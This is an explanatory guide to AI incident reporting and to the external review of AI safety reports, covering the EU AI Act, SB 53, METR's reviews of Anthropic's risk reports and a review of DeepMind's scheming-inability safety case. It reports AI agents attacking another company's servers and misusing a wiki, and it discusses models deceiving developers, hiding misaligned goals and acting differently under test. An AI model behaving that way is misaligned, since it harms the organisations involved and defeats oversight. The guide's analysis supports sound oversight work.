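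A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report in a further case, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

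The Act defines a serious incident by its harm. An agent that misuses a wiki does little damage, so a company can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report, even though a regulator could learn a great deal from the misuse about what the same agent might do elsewhere.

California's definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk. A useful exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone could fall outside the definition. The state may then learn of it only from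 the large developers' regular summaries of risk from internal use.

### Research on designing incident reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It sorts the systems by their purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

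The design of a reporting system depends on whether it is meant to help an industry learn or to hold companies to account. Few systems do both well, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary system. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The same design did poorly on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the design would transfer easily to AI, whose developers compete hard and share little technical information.

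They also recommend collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The hospital group's clinicians catch 657 of the assistant's 730 misses a year, and a button beside the draft would let them report each one as a near miss. These reports would be poor evidence of how often the assistant fails, because busy clinicians will correct the draft without reporting the miss, but they would show which messages it fails on.

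Vague definitions let companies avoid reporting. When some US states exempted encrypted data from their data breach rules, companies did not report thefts of that data even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. When rules were unclear, carmakers denied that faults were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for the same faults.

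Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems. They recommend starting with compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and keeping other reports voluntary, so that important reports aren't lost among many minor ones. They also recommend reporting AI incidents through existing channels where possible, such as to the FDA when a medical device is involved. They think companies have less discretion over reports triggered by an event than over periodic self-assessments. The carmakers' behaviour suggests that some of this discretion shifts to deciding whether an event triggers a report.

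Wei and Heim put more weight on collecting reports from many sources. Pesticides reach people through long supply chains, and US agencies learn about the damage from farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories. AI harms may be just as scattered. The two proposals are compatible if the compulsory part is narrow and the voluntary part is open to everyone, but somebody then has to combine the reports. American cybersecurity is a warning, because 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Neither study shows that reporting would prevent more harm from AI than the same money spent on testing, and Wei and Heim say they did not weigh costs against benefits.

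### What nobody can watch

Many organisations sign contracts that forbid an AI provider from storing their conversations, and a hospital has good reasons to want such a contract. Software can still check each message as it passes through, but if the provider later discovers a fault, it can't check how long the fault lasted or whom it affected. The hospital can instead keep the messages and drafts on its own servers, where it already holds patients' records, and give the provider only counts and a few anonymised examples.

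Even complete logs end when the patient closes the portal, so they can't show whether a patient who received a bad reply followed it and died or ignored it and called an ambulance.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, see even less. They receive no logs, don't know how many people use the model, and can't withdraw a faulty version. They can provide a contact address for reporting problems and search the public internet for signs of them. If the hospital's provider had built the assistant on such a model, it could still monitor its own service, but no single organisation would be able to notice that a hundred other products shared the fault.

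Linking a missed emergency to an update takes evidence from both the hospital, which knows that a patient arrived in intensive care on Tuesday, and the provider, which knows that 40 hospitals received the same update on Monday. Suppose the update causes one extra missed emergency per hospital per month. Each hospital expects about 1.2 a month with the filter, and a third of ordinary months have two or more, so no hospital would notice the increase even if it found every miss. Across all 40 hospitals, the total would rise from about 49 a month to 89, far more than chance would explain.

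People rarely report problems to the provider unprompted. In a European Commission survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. Patients will likewise complain to the hospital. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to tell the provider about serious incidents immediately. The provider's 15-day reporting period can start when the hospital learns of the incident, so if a complaints department takes 12 days to forward a letter, the provider has three days left to report it.

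The group should therefore write the exchange into its contract. The group would send the provider monthly counts of emergencies and misses by version and language, and report every serious case within a day. The provider would tell the group within two days about any serious fault that another customer has found. Providers may resist this because they would have to disclose failures that customers would otherwise never hear about.

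### When to revise the report

Some events call for a new line in the hazard log, while others undo the conclusion. The deadlines here are invented.

| Event | What the group revises | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A signal crosses its threshold, and the owner finds and fixes the cause | The hazard's row in the log | One week |
| Someone finds a new hazard or a new cause | Log, safeguards and residual risk | One month |
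| A rate leaves its limit, or a safeguard or check turns out not to have been running | The argument and the conclusion, with a new signature | Two weeks |
| A patient dies or suffers serious harm after a reply | A short incident account first, then every figure for that hazard | Two days; 60 days |
| The provider offers a new version, or the group wants to admit new patients | Everything that depends on the old evidence | Before the change, unless an agreed change plan covers it |
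| None of these | The whole report | Every six months |

Staff act on an incident before they write about it. If the record search shows one patient's data to another, the head of information security switches the search off, and the revised report later explains what happened. The two-day account can be incomplete, as under Article 73, so that nobody delays it to find the cause.

For the six-monthly review, the group can borrow the order of a medicine's benefit-risk report. It states how many messages and emergencies the assistant handled since the last edition and in total, lists the signals it opened and closed, and compares the predicted number of misses with the number found. With the filter, the prediction for six months is 7.3. Suppose the daily review found three misses and the admissions found five, with two on both lists. The method for estimating undiscovered hazards works here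 too:

3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5

That would be close to the prediction, with six misses found and one or two still unknown. With numbers this small, one more case found by both methods would lower the estimate to five, so the group should combine counts from several periods before relying on the result. If the two methods together had found 15 misses, twice the prediction, the group would not need an estimate, and the clinician who signed the report would have to decide whether to sign it again.

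## Reviewing a finished report

The clinician who signs the hospital group's report can ask its authors about anything unclear, but an insurer or another hospital may have only the text. Such a reader has to judge both whether the conclusion is right and whether the report gives good reason to believe it. These judgments can differ. In 2026, METR accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but found the evidence in Anthropic's report too weak to establish it.

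### A review from public documents

Six people with backgrounds in system safety, AI governance and machine learning reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and some had never worked on a safety case before. They published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise worked from public documents.

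Each reviewer read the safety case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. The team then drew up its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, to test whether DeepMind's account was complete. It also wrote counter-cases, in which the reviewers deliberately argued that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons why the system is safe.

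Much of the work went into replacing documents that DeepMind had not published.

| What the reviewers needed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | None in the safety case; in another paper, DeepMind wrote of significant harm to humanity and left the judgment to society | Chose their own: over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident |
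| A model of the system | No statement of whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails | Built their own |
| Limits on "internal deployment" | No list of teams or uses, in a company of about 185,000 people | Allowed for use across all of Google |
| A hazard log and risk analysis | Neither published | Worked out their own paths to harm |
| A period of validity | None | Recommended stating what behaviour would invalidate the case |

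Some of these documents may exist inside DeepMind. The reviewers noticed the gaps very early and wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case then and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. Other reviewers should check that the basic documents exist before they assess the evidence.

Readers find other faults only when they check the support for a claim. For example, DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled its support "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, and the closest thing they found was a short paragraph arguing that oversight of human employees had worked well enough in the past.

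The reviewers also praised the safety case for its clear main claim and thoughtful tests, and called DeepMind's decision to release the tests commendable. They considered the safety case more open about its structure and possible weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They worried that publishing their criticism might discourage other developers from releasing safety cases.

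The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. That is a strict standard for a research paper, which few readers would expect to include a hazard log. But DeepMind's main claim was about severe harm and internal deployment, so it needed to define both terms whatever the paper was for.

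### Reviews with access to unpublished evidence

METR's staff saw much more when they reviewed Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave them the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR assessed 15 of Anthropic's claims, rating the reasoning and the clarity of the evidence for each separately from its agreement with the claim. It agreed fully with nine claims and mostly with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR accepted the main conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the reasoning behind it and seven other claims.

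METR's main concerns were that Opus 4.6 might behave differently when it recognised a test, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR based some of its confidence on evidence from outside the report, namely that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic check by staff suggested that those environments were no more worrying than the rest, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. The model had probably performed worse than reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the flaws made METR more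 inclined to suspect undetected problems in other experiments.

### The survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models automating research as very low. Most of its tests of model autonomy had saturated, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

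METR obtained the questions and found several faults. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 45%. The survey's title referred to the threshold Anthropic hoped to rule out, and one table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

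Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault, and Anthropic was expected to correct the text.

The sample was also small. Suppose one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had seen the model do an entry-level researcher's work. A random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time:

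0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

METR also objected that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up dramatically.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. A headline such as "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been accurate about the risk, but it would have wrongly implied that METR found the report's evidence sufficient.

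METR officially started its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

### The August report and its later reviews

The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, had gained the power to demand an external review. The Trust had not requested one when Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. METR has since published reviews of two sections of the report.

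The first review covers misalignment, for which Anthropic had just raised the risk level to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

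The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for it as part of a wider assessment that METR had begun on 12 August, two days before the Risk Report came out. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Anthropic had written in its report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed about the level of risk would miss this dispute over the threshold.

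### Scores for safety frameworks

Reviewers can also score against a fixed list of criteria, which makes companies easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria. They published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each of the 780 scores, so anyone can challenge an individual score.

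The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The totals could be low partly because the criteria are too demanding for a young field. The right-hand column is a fairer benchmark because at least one developer had already committed to each practice it includes. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy practices from older industries. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

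A framework is a set of commitments, so even a high score doesn't show that a company keeps them or that a particular safety report is sound. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring requires judgment. They also adapted their criteria from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its 34% score applies to an older version.

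### Authors look for confirmation

The people who write a safety report often work for an organisation that wants to use or sell the system, and may give too much weight to evidence in its favour. This can happen without any dishonesty, as in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied a higher risk, so the follow-up conversations could lower the apparent risk but not raise it. METR had seen summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone.

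Outsiders can review a safety report even though they may not know the system well enough to write it, provided the developer gives them information and doesn't control what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for such reviews, including that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which also support its own research. METR could lose these benefits if it fell out with a developer, so it is not completely independent.

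Anthropic also had a right to veto METR's review of the February report's section on automated research, but did not use it. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the section, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. The terms changed in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, such as those of customer data.

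Outsiders can instead write the report themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers don't control the argument in such a report, though METR still needed their cooperation to see inside the companies.

### Redactions can hide what matters

A redacted report may lack the evidence a reader most needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was based on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence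 was open to several interpretations, and METR warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good reason to withhold technical details. McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity, but protecting the company is a weaker reason to keep safety evidence from the public.

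Redactions don't always undermine a report. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 contained five, and METR thought that disclosing those passages would have had some downside for the company and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. METR thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them, but said the hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions. In November, METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A developer can allow such statements without revealing its secrets, and a reader should be wary of a heavily redacted report without them.

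### Paperwork can replace analysis

The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry, is a well-known warning about safety reports that nobody takes seriously. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it declared the work finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Even with an independent reviewer, somebody therefore has to check what the reviewer read and which questions they asked.

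Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people closest to the aircraft write more of them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to encourage authors to look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe.

AI developers can fall into the same habit. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case warned that such a document improves understanding only in an organisation that doesn't treat it as a "compliance deliverable". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 because he thought the industry was not being nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that specific rules and new laws would not solve the problem without a change in culture. His resignation is a reason to ask what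 a company did differently because of its report, though it is not evidence that any particular report was wrong.

There is also evidence that safety reports can be worth the effort. Thezvi had been sceptical of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports but changed his mind after the company disclosed alarming facts it was not obliged to reveal. Because Anthropic had published a rating in February, it had a specific claim to correct in August, after it discovered the missing safeguards on its contractors' platforms.

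Reports become more useful when they include dissent. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the section on misalignment. The published review criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment, and suggested that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not delay publication to address them in more detail.

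The model took 24 minutes to produce its review, which began with a note about the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models. Such a review can't replace an outside one. The review also showed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. A short statement from each side would have shown readers which evidence the disagreement depended on.

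### A reviewer's checklist

A reader can use the questions below without special access. The signs are reasons to ask the authors for more information, but they don't prove that the system is dangerous, since a poor report can describe a safe system. It makes sense to settle the first five questions before studying the evidence in detail.

| Question | Sign of a fault in the text |
|---|---|
| 1. Which decision does the report support, and who made it? | No decision, date or name, so the text could equally be a research paper |
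| 2. Which harms does the conclusion cover, and how much risk is acceptable? | Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no definition or number |
| 3. What is the system, and where does it run? | A model's name, but no list of its tools, users and places of use |
| 4. How many people encounter each hazard, and how often? | Failure rates per test, but no expected total in use |
| 5. How did the authors look for hazards? | No hazard log, or a reassuring summary despite many open entries |
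| 6. Does the evidence support the claim it accompanies? | A reference that leads to an analogy, an older version of the system or a weaker claim |
| 7. Could the main test have produced bad news? | No pass mark fixed beforehand, or a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" |
| 8. Did the authors treat welcome and unwelcome results alike? | Follow-up checks or exclusions only for results that pointed to a higher risk |
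| 9. What is missing from the public version? | Redactions without reasons, and no outsider who has read the full text and explains whether they matter |
| 10. When does the conclusion expire? | No version, coverage date or list of events that would end it |
| 11. Who disagrees, and could they publish freely? | No dissent or stated weak points, or a reviewer who needed the developer's permission |
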